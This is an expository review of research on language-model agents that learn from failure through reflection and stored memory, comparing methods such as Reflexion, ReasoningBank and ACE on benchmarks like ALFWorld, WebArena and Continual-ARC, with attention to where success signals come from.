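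In one task from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have found the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, and switched on the lamp. The agent succeeded because it had recorded where the lamp was, and its diagnosis that it should have found the lamp first made no difference.

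### Where the success signal came from

| Task | How the loop detected success or failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | The environment reports completion; a fixed rule or a language model detects failure | 130 tasks solved with the rule, 22 points more than with retries alone |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions | Comparison with the true answer | GPT-4: 39 → 51% when searching Wikipedia, 68 → 80% with the relevant text supplied |
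| HumanEval, short Python programs | Tests written by the model | 80.1 → 91.0% |
| MBPP, short Python programs | Tests written by the model | 80.1 → 77.1% |

In ALFWorld, the completion message is external feedback. The rule for failure stops an attempt when the agent has repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions. This rule requires no knowledge of the right solution. The agents without reflections also started over at these points, so the experiment compared reflection with plain retries.

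On HotPotQA, the harness checked each answer against oracle labels and let the agent retry only after a wrong one, so the agent could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. Shinn and colleagues also tried giving the agent the transcript of its last attempt without a reflection. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by another 8 points.

Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request. After four attempts at each of 100 requests, the agent showed no sign of improving, and the researchers stopped the experiment. They concluded that the task needs more varied exploration than Reflexion produces. ALFWorld shows the agent which actions are possible, but in WebShop the agent has to think of a different search query.

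### Tests the agent writes itself

In the programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests. The harness discarded any that were not valid code and kept up to six. Running them gave the agent a real observation, but the expected results came from the model, as with the login page.

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the model's program sorts the list and returns the second number from the end. The model tests it on [4, 9, 7], expecting 7, and on [10, 2], expecting 2. On [5, 5, 3] the program would return 5 instead of 3, but the model overlooked repeated numbers when writing both the program and the tests. Because both tests pass, the loop ends after the first attempt and the model never writes a reflection.

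The agent submits programs that pass its own tests, but 16.3 per cent of these were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. If the MBPP rate held for every program, accuracy could not rise above 83.7 per cent, even if the agent retried until every program passed. GPT-4 already scored 80.1 per cent with a single attempt, so retrying would add at most 3.6 percentage points.

The tests also rejected correct programs, which made up 59 per cent of rejections on MBPP and 40 per cent on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues consider this the less serious error, because the model can identify the faulty test and leave the program unchanged. The three-point loss on MBPP suggests that it did not always do so.

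Reflexion separated the effects of testing and reflection on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60 per cent with one attempt, 52 per cent with reflection but no tests, 60 per cent with tests but no reflection, and 68 per cent with both. Without tests, the agent could not tell when to stop and made harmful edits to its programs. The pattern is plausible, but each eight-point difference is only four problems.

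Coding agents now often write tests without a special loop. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 84 per cent of the issues and resolved 74 per cent, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2 per cent and resolved 72 per cent. The paper also tested four of the models with prompts changed to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of resolved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

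This doesn't show that running code is useless, because an agent that writes no new test files can still run the project's existing tests, which people wrote. The agents' own test files also contained more statements that print values than statements that check them, so the agents seem to have used these files largely to see what the code did.

### The same number of fresh attempts

Reflection has to beat the same number of fresh attempts. If each attempt succeeds with chance p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

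1 − (1 − p)^k

Without any signal, the agent cannot tell which attempt to submit, and choosing one at random is no better than making a single attempt.

When an agent is told whether its attempt succeeded, plain retries can be very effective. In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a baseline agent on WebShop with ordinary reinforcement learning. It solved 66.9 per cent of the tasks on its first attempt, 87.8 per cent within two attempts and 97.1 per cent within three. Independent attempts, each with a 66.9 per cent chance of success, would give 89.0 per cent within two and 96.4 per cent within three.

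The formula applies to a single task, and applying it to an average success rate can badly overstate the total when tasks differ in difficulty. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) repeated the HotPotQA experiment with GPT-4o mini, which answered 36 per cent of the questions correctly at first. From that average, the formula predicts 89 per cent after five attempts. Without reflections, the agent reached only 50 per cent, because it had almost no chance of success on most of the questions it had failed.

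Those 14 extra questions still matter because Shinn and colleagues reported in 2023 that agents without reflections solved none of the questions they had failed at first. In the new experiment, the agent reached 49 per cent with reflections, one percentage point less than without them.

Bai and colleagues also compared Reflexion with plain retries on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of short browser tasks. Each agent had up to six attempts, and both methods continued from the same first attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

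| Model | MiniWoB, retries | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retries | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is well outside the margin of error, so the 2023 failure was not a permanent limit of the method. But reflection made GLM-4.7-FlashX slightly worse on both sets of tasks. The comparison also favours Reflexion in one respect, because it matches the number of attempts but does not account for the extra computation needed to write and read reflections.

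A reflection can lower the score by committing the agent to a wrong explanation. Bai and colleagues tested an agent on ALFWorld while varying how often it saw its stored reflections on later attempts. The agent solved 76.1 per cent of the tasks when it always saw them, 74.6 per cent when it never saw them, and 81.3 per cent when it saw them on all but a random quarter of those attempts. These differences were within the margin of error. The results on individual tasks are more informative, because the agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that the agent without them missed, but missed 13 that the agent without them solved.

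Their own method, VEX², has the model list several possible strategies after each failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. After one failed purchase with five attempts left, the model assigned three to trying a different product, two to checking the current product's options, and none to repeating the purchase. VEX² did better than plain retries in all six combinations of model and task, by 1.6 to 17 points, and the improvement was clear in four of them.

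Showing a small model its failed attempt can hurt its next one. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on 378 programming tasks and varied what the retry prompt contained.

| Added to the task on a retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
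| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

After seeing its failed program, a model wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 per cent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when it started afresh. Reflection reduced this repetition somewhat but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as a fresh start. With test output, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than with a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than with fresh retries. The shortfall against fresh retries was smaller for more capable models, presumably because their failed programs were closer to correct.

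Reflection helped much more in *DecompGym* (2026), where agents write programs that solve large optimisation problems by splitting them up. Of the 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with a reflection solved 94 and one fresh attempt solved 67. An audit rejected 64 fresh retries but only five retries with reflection. Nearly all of the 64 failed the audit because the agent claimed without proof that its solution was the best possible. An agent that starts afresh has no information about why an earlier attempt failed. After ten attempts the difference had shrunk to seven cases out of 972. The agent that reflected also saw its previous program, and the experiment does not separate the effect of seeing the program from that of reflection.

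When the feedback does not identify the fault, the model must find the fault itself, which it often fails to do. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), every model's pass rate on an open-ended task rose after reflection, but 85 per cent of the new attempts repeated the kind of failure the model had just reflected on.

### Training a model to reflect

If a retry succeeds after a reflection, the reflection was probably useful, and a developer can reward the model for writing it. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) does this, using an external verifier to identify failed answers and check the retries.

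*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea so that the model no longer needs to reflect after training. The model attempts a task x and receives written feedback and a reward r₁. If r₁ is low, it writes a reflection Δ and makes a second attempt y₂ with Δ in its context. The second attempt earns a reward r₂, and the reflection gets the same reward. Reinforcement learning then makes well-rewarded attempts and reflections more likely. The model also trains on its successful second attempts with the reflection removed, so that it learns to produce y₂ from x alone. Reflections that worked go into a memory, which the model sees when it writes new ones.

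The tasks were HotpotQA and two grid puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban, whose rules the model had to discover by playing. The table gives the final reward, out of a maximum of 1. In the version without reflection, the model received its first attempt and a general instruction to improve.

| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method | Without reflection | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
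| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The full method beat ordinary training in all six cases, with roughly equal computation per task. The largest gain was Qwen's on Sokoban, and about two thirds of it came without any written reflection, as the score went from 0.06 to 0.59. That part must come from the rest of the procedure, which includes the second attempt and the training on successes. Memory mattered less, and it hurt Olmo's performance on Sokoban. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model that reflects poorly can store mistaken reflections early and then keep reusing them.

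RetroAgent rewards the agent partly on its own assessment. After each attempt it writes a lesson for later use, predicts whether the attempt succeeded, and estimates the share φ of the task's steps that it completed. If Φ is the best average success rate the agent has reached so far on that task, the extra reward is

R_int = max(φ − Φ, 0)

A failed attempt can earn a reward, added to the one from the environment, if the agent judges that it got further than its record would suggest. In one version, the agent is told the outcome before it reflects. In the other, it has to judge from the trajectory alone, and it earns a further reward for predicting the outcome correctly. That further reward is a multiple of the environment's reward, so if a failed attempt earns zero from the environment, the agent earns nothing for recognising the failure.

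With Qwen2.5-7B, the version that learns to judge its own success solved 95.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.3 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. It reached 82.3 per cent on WebShop, up from 66.9, and 38.3 per cent on Sokoban, up from 11.2. Zhang and colleagues found that about half of the 15-point gain on WebShop came from a change in how the algorithm adds up rewards over the steps of an attempt, which raised the baseline to 74.7 per cent without any reflection. Adding the self-assessed progress reward raised the score to 79.7. When the researchers replaced the agent's estimate with the environment's success-or-failure signal, the score was 75.0, so the estimate seems to carry useful information.

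When the agent got no reward for judging its own attempts correctly, its judgements became less accurate as it got better at the task. Removing that reward from the full system lowered its WebShop score from 82.3 to 75.8 per cent. The agent's self-assessment therefore depended on training with external verdicts.

An agent can also use reflection to choose where to restart. In Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Internalizing Agency from Reflective Experience*, the agent names the step where it went wrong, and the harness restarts it from there with a written suggestion. On competitive programming problems, with the same number of program runs for each method, Qwen2.5-72B solved 48.7 per cent with independent sampling, 49.5 with repeated refinement and 54.3 with these restarts.

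Ge and colleagues then trained the model to take the corrected step without the suggestion. It solved 47.9 per cent of the problems within 128 attempts, compared with 37.0 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. On the first attempt, however, it solved only 17.1 per cent, compared with 20.5 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. The training widened the range of solutions the model could find but did not make it better at choosing one, so the benefit depends on having a checker to pick out the successful attempt.

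*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to cope with unreliable tools, also depends on external feedback. It uses a collection of 24,510 real error messages to corrupt the results that tools return during training, then keeps only the recoveries that a verifier confirms completed the task. All of these methods teach a model to make better use of failure, but they rely on an external signal to determine what counts as failure.

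### Rules that can be run against the record

An agent can use a full record of what it has seen to test some of its beliefs without an external verdict. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studied this in 25 puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few unnamed actions, and must work out the rules by playing. The only verdict is a score that rises when it clears a level.

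Their first agent stored what it learned as prose, and repeatedly condensed 2,416 entries into 106. It once guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed the guess under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and from then on treated it as fact. The agent had no way to test the guess against what had happened in the game.

In the later design the harness logs every action and every resulting board, and the agent writes its rules as short programs. Such a rule is a function f that predicts the next board from the current board s and the action a. The agent can run it over the whole log and check whether

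f(sₜ, aₜ) = sₜ₊₁

at every step t. A single mismatch exposes an error in the rule. This check is stronger than a test the agent has made up, because the expected results come from the game and not from the model. It also costs nothing in these games, which count only the moves an agent plays.

The later agents still kept prose notes alongside their programs, but without such a check the notes could contradict themselves. In one game the agent first wrote that the player takes up two cells, which was right. It later added a "correction" to one cell, and 80 moves after that it went back to two. Both versions stayed in the file, 65 lines apart, with neither marked as withdrawn, and the agent had to consult the log to settle such contradictions.

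Wu and colleagues do not count how many errors the replays caught, and they did not compare prose with code in a controlled experiment. Programs alone were not enough to clear most levels. Runs with Claude Opus 5 cleared 179 to 183 of the 183 levels, while runs with the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B used the same kind of memory and cleared 34 to 42.

Replay also cannot expose a rule that held throughout the log but later stops holding. In one game, the direction of a control reversed on level 5 and again on level 6. All three Opus 5 runs carried the old direction into level 5. Two of them then rewrote their programs to make the direction an input set separately for each level, and they found the right value within a few moves on level 6. The third kept the direction fixed and corrected its value for level 5, which made it wrong again on level 6.

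## Keeping lessons from one task to the next

The methods in the previous section help an agent with a task it has already tried. To do better on a different task, the agent and its harness must correctly judge whether the first attempt succeeded, write down something worth keeping, retrieve it when it is relevant, and use it. If the agent fails on the new task, its score does not show which of these steps went wrong.

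### One web task, step by step

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory system that carries out all four steps without labels. In one example from a simulated online shop, a customer asks for the date of their first purchase. An agent without memory looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one.

When the agent has memory, the harness first turns the request into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the harness compares this embedding with those of earlier requests and retrieves the lessons from the closest match. Here, those lessons included a hint that pointed to the full order history.

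The harness then adds the lessons to the agent's instructions and prompts it to discuss, before each action, whether each lesson applies. The agent opened the full order history and found the earliest order.

The same model then judges the attempt a "success" or "failure" based on the request, the record of actions, the final state of the page and the agent's reply. Its instructions include checking that the agent did enough to support its answer. For example, an agent asked for a shop's most-searched items should first have sorted the items by number of searches.

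Finally, the model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. After a success it explains why the attempt worked, and after a failure it explains how to avoid the mistake. The lessons are supposed to apply beyond one website, so a suitable one here might be to check the complete list before picking the first or last item. The harness adds the lessons to the store and never removes any.

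If the judge wrongly accepts an answer, the model can save a mistake as advice. If the judge had accepted the date of the latest order, the model would have had to explain why reading the recent orders was a good strategy. It could later retrieve that explanation when handling a similar request.

### Six ways to store experience

The main designs differ in what they keep and in who decides whether an attempt succeeded. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) stored whole successful attempts. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a playbook called ACE and compared it with the earlier Dynamic Cheatsheet. Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with Agent Workflow Memory. The result for ExpeL comes from *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*,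 in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered ExpeL's stored rules to see whether they mattered.

The table shows success rates before and after adding memory, except for ExpeL. WebArena tests agents on simulated websites, and AppWorld tests them in simulated apps that they operate by writing code. The tests used different models, so final scores can be compared between designs only if the starting scores match.

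| Design | What it keeps | Who decides what succeeded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attempts | Full records of successes | The environment | ALFWorld: 73 → 89% |
| ExpeL | General rules and records of successes | The environment | HotpotQA: 53% with its rules intact, 47 to 56% with them altered |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Routines that successful attempts share | A language model judge | WebArena: 40.5 → 44.1% |
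| Dynamic Cheatsheet | One document of tips and code, rewritten after each task | The model, or labels if available | AppWorld, no labels: 42.4 → 51.9% |
| ACE | A playbook of short, separate entries | The model, or labels if available | AppWorld, no labels: 42.4 → 57.2% |
| ReasoningBank | Strategies from successes and failures | A language model judge | WebArena: 40.5 → 48.8% |

Sarukkai and colleagues' agent starts with a few examples from people and adds its own successful attempts at training tasks. At each step of a new task, the harness retrieves the parts of earlier attempts that best fit the current situation. The method raised the success rate from 55 to 64 per cent on Wordcraft, a game of combining elements, and from 75 to 79 per cent on database queries. The original agent would have reached about the same scores with two or three attempts at each task.

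A successful attempt can still be a bad example, because the agent may have succeeded despite some poor decisions. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore rated each stored attempt τ by what happened when the agent retrieved it:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if the agent solved task i and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is how many times it retrieved τ during that task. An example that the agent retrieved four times in a task it solved and once in a task it failed has a Q of 0.8. The measure could favour examples that come up in easy tasks, but the method limits this by comparing only successful attempts at the same training task.

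Results also varied between runs, because differences in a few early examples influenced everything the agent collected later. To reduce this variation, the researchers grew several stores in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best. Together with the Q ratings, this raised success on ALFWorld to 93 per cent. Both refinements also use the environment's signal of whether a task succeeded, so they make the agent more dependent on external feedback.

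ExpeL has a separate training phase in which the agent retries failed tasks using reflections. A model then extracts general rules from the successes and failures. On a new task, the agent receives these rules along with records of successes on similar tasks.

The benefit of Agent Workflow Memory depends more on the model. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests on WebArena, it raised the score by 3.6 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it by 0.9 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReasoningBank added 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points with the same models, respectively. It also raised the share of real software issues that Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved from 34.2 to 38.8 per cent.

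Ouyang and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to learning from failures. On the 187 shopping tasks in WebArena, ReasoningBank solved 46.5 per cent when it used only successes and 49.7 per cent when it also used failures. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent. These differences are only six and four tasks, so they are weak evidence about the effect of using failures.

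The comparison with extra attempts is more convincing. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0 per cent of the shopping tasks with a single attempt at each. When it made five attempts at each task and chose one itself, it solved 42.2 per cent. With ReasoningBank and a single attempt, it solved 49.7 per cent. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 52.4 per cent of the tasks, so on about 10 per cent of the tasks the agent had a successful attempt but chose a failed one. ReasoningBank used only about 4 per cent more tokens per task than a single attempt without memory.

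The score was highest when the agent retrieved lessons from one earlier task, and it fell to 44.4 per cent when the agent retrieved lessons from four.

Dynamic Cheatsheet has a different weakness, because the model rewrites the whole document each time and can lose most of it in one step. In a test on AppWorld, the document had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent reached without memory.

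ACE avoids rewriting the whole playbook by dividing the work among three roles. A generator attempts the task, a reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then merges these entries into the playbook. Each entry has counters for how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful.

ACE's published design also removes near-duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the public code only adds entries and does not prune them effectively. The researchers had to cap the playbook at 100 entries to keep it from getting too long.

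### What ACE learns without labels

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with and without showing the reflector the true answers. In the results below, the model first built a playbook by going through training tasks up to five times, then used it on separate test tasks. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 categories, and in Formula, it does financial calculations.

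| Model and task | No playbook | Playbook with labels | Playbook without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AppWorld | 34.6 | 40.5 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.1, AppWorld (normal tasks only) | 54.2 | 60.2 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FiNER | 66.6 | 73.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.1, FiNER | 73.5 | 81.0 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
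| GPT-OSS-120B, Formula | 71.5 | 88.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.1, Formula | 73.0 | 84.5 | 76.5 |

On AppWorld, the labels made little difference. The agent runs code and sees whether it works, so it can learn how to use an app without knowing whether it completed the whole task. The result is strong evidence that an agent can learn from what it observes in its environment, but not that a model can learn from its own judgement alone.

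The agent also learned while working through the test tasks. DeepSeek started with an empty playbook, updated it after each task without labels, and averaged 56.1 per cent. When it started with a playbook from the training tasks, it averaged 59.5 per cent.

On FiNER, the model chooses a category and sees no result that would show whether the choice was correct. DeepSeek gained 7.6 points with labels and only 0.4 without them. When it updated its playbook during the test without labels, its score fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. Without labels, Dynamic Cheatsheet also lowered DeepSeek's scores, from 70.7 to 68.3 per cent on FiNER and from 67.5 to 62.5 per cent on Formula, the other financial task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stored text can pick up misleading lessons when feedback is unreliable.

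Formula fits this explanation less well. DeepSeek kept most of its gain there without labels, perhaps because it could check calculations or learn to present its answers more consistently. Without labels, GPT-5.1 gained only 3.5 points on Formula but kept more than half of its gain on FiNER. Learning is less reliable without feedback, but the type of task does not fully predict the result.

The AppWorld gains also don't seem to come from longer answers. In one comparison, the agent read more than twice as much text with the playbook as without it, but wrote about 7 per cent less.

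### How accurate the judge has to be

Ouyang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as ReasoningBank's judge, correctly assessed its own attempts at the shopping tasks 72.7 per cent of the time. They then simulated judges with accuracies from 50 to 100 per cent by reversing some of the true verdicts at random. The agent's success rate was similar for judges between 70 and 90 per cent accurate, and highest with a perfect judge.

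This suggests that a memory system can tolerate many wrong verdicts, but random errors are probably less harmful than a model's real ones. A model that judges its own work may repeat the mistake it made in the task, as can happen when an agent writes its own tests. It would then store the same bad advice repeatedly, whereas random errors fall on unrelated tasks and are less likely to reinforce one another.

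Judge accuracy could also matter little because the agent makes little use of the lessons' content.

### What happens when researchers corrupt the memory

Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility by damaging stored experience and measuring the effect on success. They distinguished raw experience (step-by-step records of earlier attempts) from condensed experience (rules or summaries drawn from those records). Their experiments covered ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, a system for teams of agents. They used nine benchmarks and 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 models of several sizes.

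| Change | Raw records | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Remove the content but keep the introductory line | The same |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Irrelevant | Substitute records of unrelated tasks | Substitute unrelated general statements |
| Corrupt | Not used | Replace some words with error markers |
| Filler | Not used | Replace all the text with symbols |

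The corrupted lessons are the weakest of these tests because most of the text in the published example is still readable. The symbols and the irrelevant statements, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", contain nothing useful for the agent to follow.

In interactive tasks, damaging raw records often greatly reduced success. GPT-5.2's success on ALFWorld with G-Memory fell from 75.4 to 47.0 per cent when the researchers shuffled the steps in records the agents had collected themselves. For Qwen3-235B, replacing a set of curated records with irrelevant ones reduced success from 78.4 to 47.8 per cent, while replacing the condensed lessons with symbols left it at 77.6 per cent.

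Some of the loss may come from misleading examples rather than missing information. When the researchers emptied Qwen's self-collected records instead of replacing them with something wrong, success fell by only 6.8 points.

ReasoningBank is a cleaner test of condensed lessons because it gives the agent no raw records that could distract it from them. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But the model did about as well, and sometimes slightly better, when irrelevant statements or symbols replaced the lessons. Changing the lessons in these ways also had only small or inconsistent effects on Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

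This makes it harder to credit ReasoningBank's gains to what it has learned. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a block of text may help. The instruction to consider each lesson before acting might also make the agent more careful, whatever the lessons contain.

As with revision, however, the average can stay steady while lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others. Zhao and colleagues found tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. In one, the agent applied a lesson where it did not fit. A customer wanted to know the refund on a cancelled order, and the agent cited a stored lesson that advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. It relied on the visible total and failed. Without the lesson, it opened the details and gave the correct amount.

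Zhao and colleagues suggest that some lessons are too vague or do not fit the current task. Qwen3-32B failed some tasks only when it had lessons, and distraction from the customer's request accounted for 62 to 79 per cent of these failures, depending on the type of website. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures were split more evenly among distraction, wrong assumptions about the page, and jumping to conclusions.

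A second proposed cause is the way models process long prompts. The researchers estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen3 models. Condensed lessons had little influence in any layer of the network, while the record of the current task dominated in the later layers. Larger models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to changes in the lessons, even though they had written those lessons themselves.

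The third is that some tasks require little experience. With Qwen3-32B, ExpeL scored 62 and 48 per cent on two sets of questions that require several facts. With various changes to its records or rules, it scored 63 to 65 per cent on the first set and 43 to 47 per cent on the second. The model could apparently answer most of the questions it got right from its existing knowledge.

The results do not mean that agents should always store raw records. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, a method that retrieved such records added only 0.9 to 1.6 points on WebArena, compared with the 16 points Sarukkai and colleagues gained on ALFWorld. ALFWorld tasks are more alike, so an earlier solution is more likely to fit. Zhao and colleagues also did not test ACE, whose entries can include code and specific details about tools, which may be easier for an agent to apply than general advice.

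### Training a model to write better lessons

Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, tested whether a model can learn to write lessons that help with unseen tasks. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an actor and a reflector. In each of ten rounds, the actor attempted a new batch of three or five tasks, with one chance at each. The reflector then read the transcripts and wrote new instructions for the actor to use in the next round.

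The researchers trained only the reflector. During training, the actor repeated the previous batch with the new instructions, and the reflector's reward was the actor's average result:

reward = (1/k) Σ R(eⱼ, s)

where k is the number of tasks in the batch and R(eⱼ, s) is the actor's reward on task eⱼ with instructions s. The reflector's prompt asked for instructions that would help with future tasks, to discourage it from writing out solutions to the old ones.

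Shalev and colleagues also used different types of task for training and testing, to prevent the reflector from memorising good instructions for the test. In ALFWorld, for example, they trained the reflector on tasks such as heating and cleaning objects and tested it on cooling them.

With batches of three, the actor solved 13.3 per cent of the cooling tasks using its initial instructions, 42.4 per cent using the best instructions from an untrained reflector, and 49.2 per cent using the best from a trained reflector. The trained reflector did better in 11 of 12 comparisons across ALFWorld and MiniHack, a set of tasks in small grid worlds.

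Training a reflector in one environment sometimes helped in a very different one. A reflector trained on MiniHack with batches of five beat the untrained one on four of the six types of ALFWorld task, and raised the success rate on heating tasks from 21.9 to 40.6 per cent. A reflector trained with batches of three did worse than the untrained one on all six types. Shalev and colleagues suggest that the smaller batches contained too few successes to learn from.

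These experiments used external feedback throughout. The transcripts given to the reflector included whether each attempt had succeeded, and the environment supplied the reflector's training reward. After ten rounds, the researchers also chose the instructions that scored highest on a fixed set of test tasks and reported that same score, which exaggerates the improvement over the initial instructions. The comparison between trained and untrained reflectors is fairer because the researchers chose the best result for both.

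The selection also complicates the finding that performance kept improving after the fourth round, the last one in the training data. The reported curve shows the best score so far, which cannot fall even if the latest instructions are worse. An agent in actual use would have to decide without such a test whether to keep its new instructions.

### When each task comes only once

In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) studied agents that meet each task only once. This setting matters when an agent can't undo its actions and try again, such as when it emails the wrong customer.

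Hu first tried to improve ACE by giving memory to the part that updates the playbook, so that it could learn from its earlier updates. One version also practised beforehand with repeated attempts. Neither version reliably beat the corresponding ACE-style agent on AppWorld. With a smaller model, the added memory made the playbook much larger and performance worse, which suggests that unchecked growth is harmful.

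Hu then tested ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with a wider variety of tools and tasks, and found no consistent improvement over agents that did not learn. AppWorld's tasks are related and reuse the same interfaces, so a lesson has more chances to be useful there. That may explain the difference, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Hu built an automated process to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed, using the agents' transcripts and the benchmark's internal files. All 74 reports identified problems with the benchmark, while only 35 also contained well-supported evidence of a mistake by the agent. In the other 39 cases, an agent told that it had failed might have written a lesson to correct a mistake it had not made. Hu selected these tasks for their high failure rates, so the results do not show how common benchmark problems are across Toolathlon.

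## Tests of learning over long streams of tasks

When an agent attempts each task only once, as in Hu's study, its notes can help only if they apply to other tasks. Longer tests repeat some tasks and reserve others for later, which lets researchers see what kind of learning took place.

A rising score shows that an agent has learned from its experience only if other explanations are ruled out. Comparing the agent with a reset control, whose memory is wiped before each task, rules out easier tasks and existing skill, and testing on fresh inputs rules out stored answers. An agent that passes both checks may still have learned only rules for tasks it has met (memorisation). Showing that it has become better at new tasks (generalisation) requires a separate test on tasks it did not meet while learning.

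A score can also fall while an agent learns. In Continual-ARC, Lenton and colleagues ran simple programs with no memory on puzzles that came back with fresh inputs. The programs used more of their allowance on returning puzzles than on new ones, by 3 percentage points with Qwen3.5-9B and by 16 with GPT-6 Luna at medium effort. Forgetting could not have caused this, so the returning puzzles were presumably harder. With GPT-6 Luna, an agent whose memory cut its use of the allowance by ten percentage points could still have used more on returning puzzles than on new ones.

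### The Continual-ARC stream

Continual-ARC takes its tasks from ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another. For example, one rule enlarges every cell into a block. The learner sees an input grid and must produce the output grid. A generator supplies fresh inputs for each rule.

The main stream has 25 rules and 200 puzzles, eight for each rule. At most four rules are active at a time. A rule typically appears about three times, then is inactive for about thirty puzzles before it can appear again. The median gap between two puzzles with the same rule is 5 puzzles, and the longest is 141. Each puzzle starts a new conversation, and only what the learner has stored carries over.

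Every puzzle comes with a label that identifies its rule, so the learner does not have to recognise a rule it has seen before. The labels change from run to run because a program could otherwise use them to look up published solutions and solve every puzzle without learning.

The learner has a budget of 16 points for each puzzle. When it submits a grid, the environment returns only "correct" or "incorrect", and each incorrect answer uses one point. The learner can also use one point to request a demonstration, which is another input with its correct output. It can give up to eight wrong answers and request up to eight demonstrations. If it fails to solve the puzzle, it loses all 16 points, however few demonstrations it requested. If it solves the puzzle after two wrong answers and two demonstrations, it has used 4 points, or 25 per cent of its budget.

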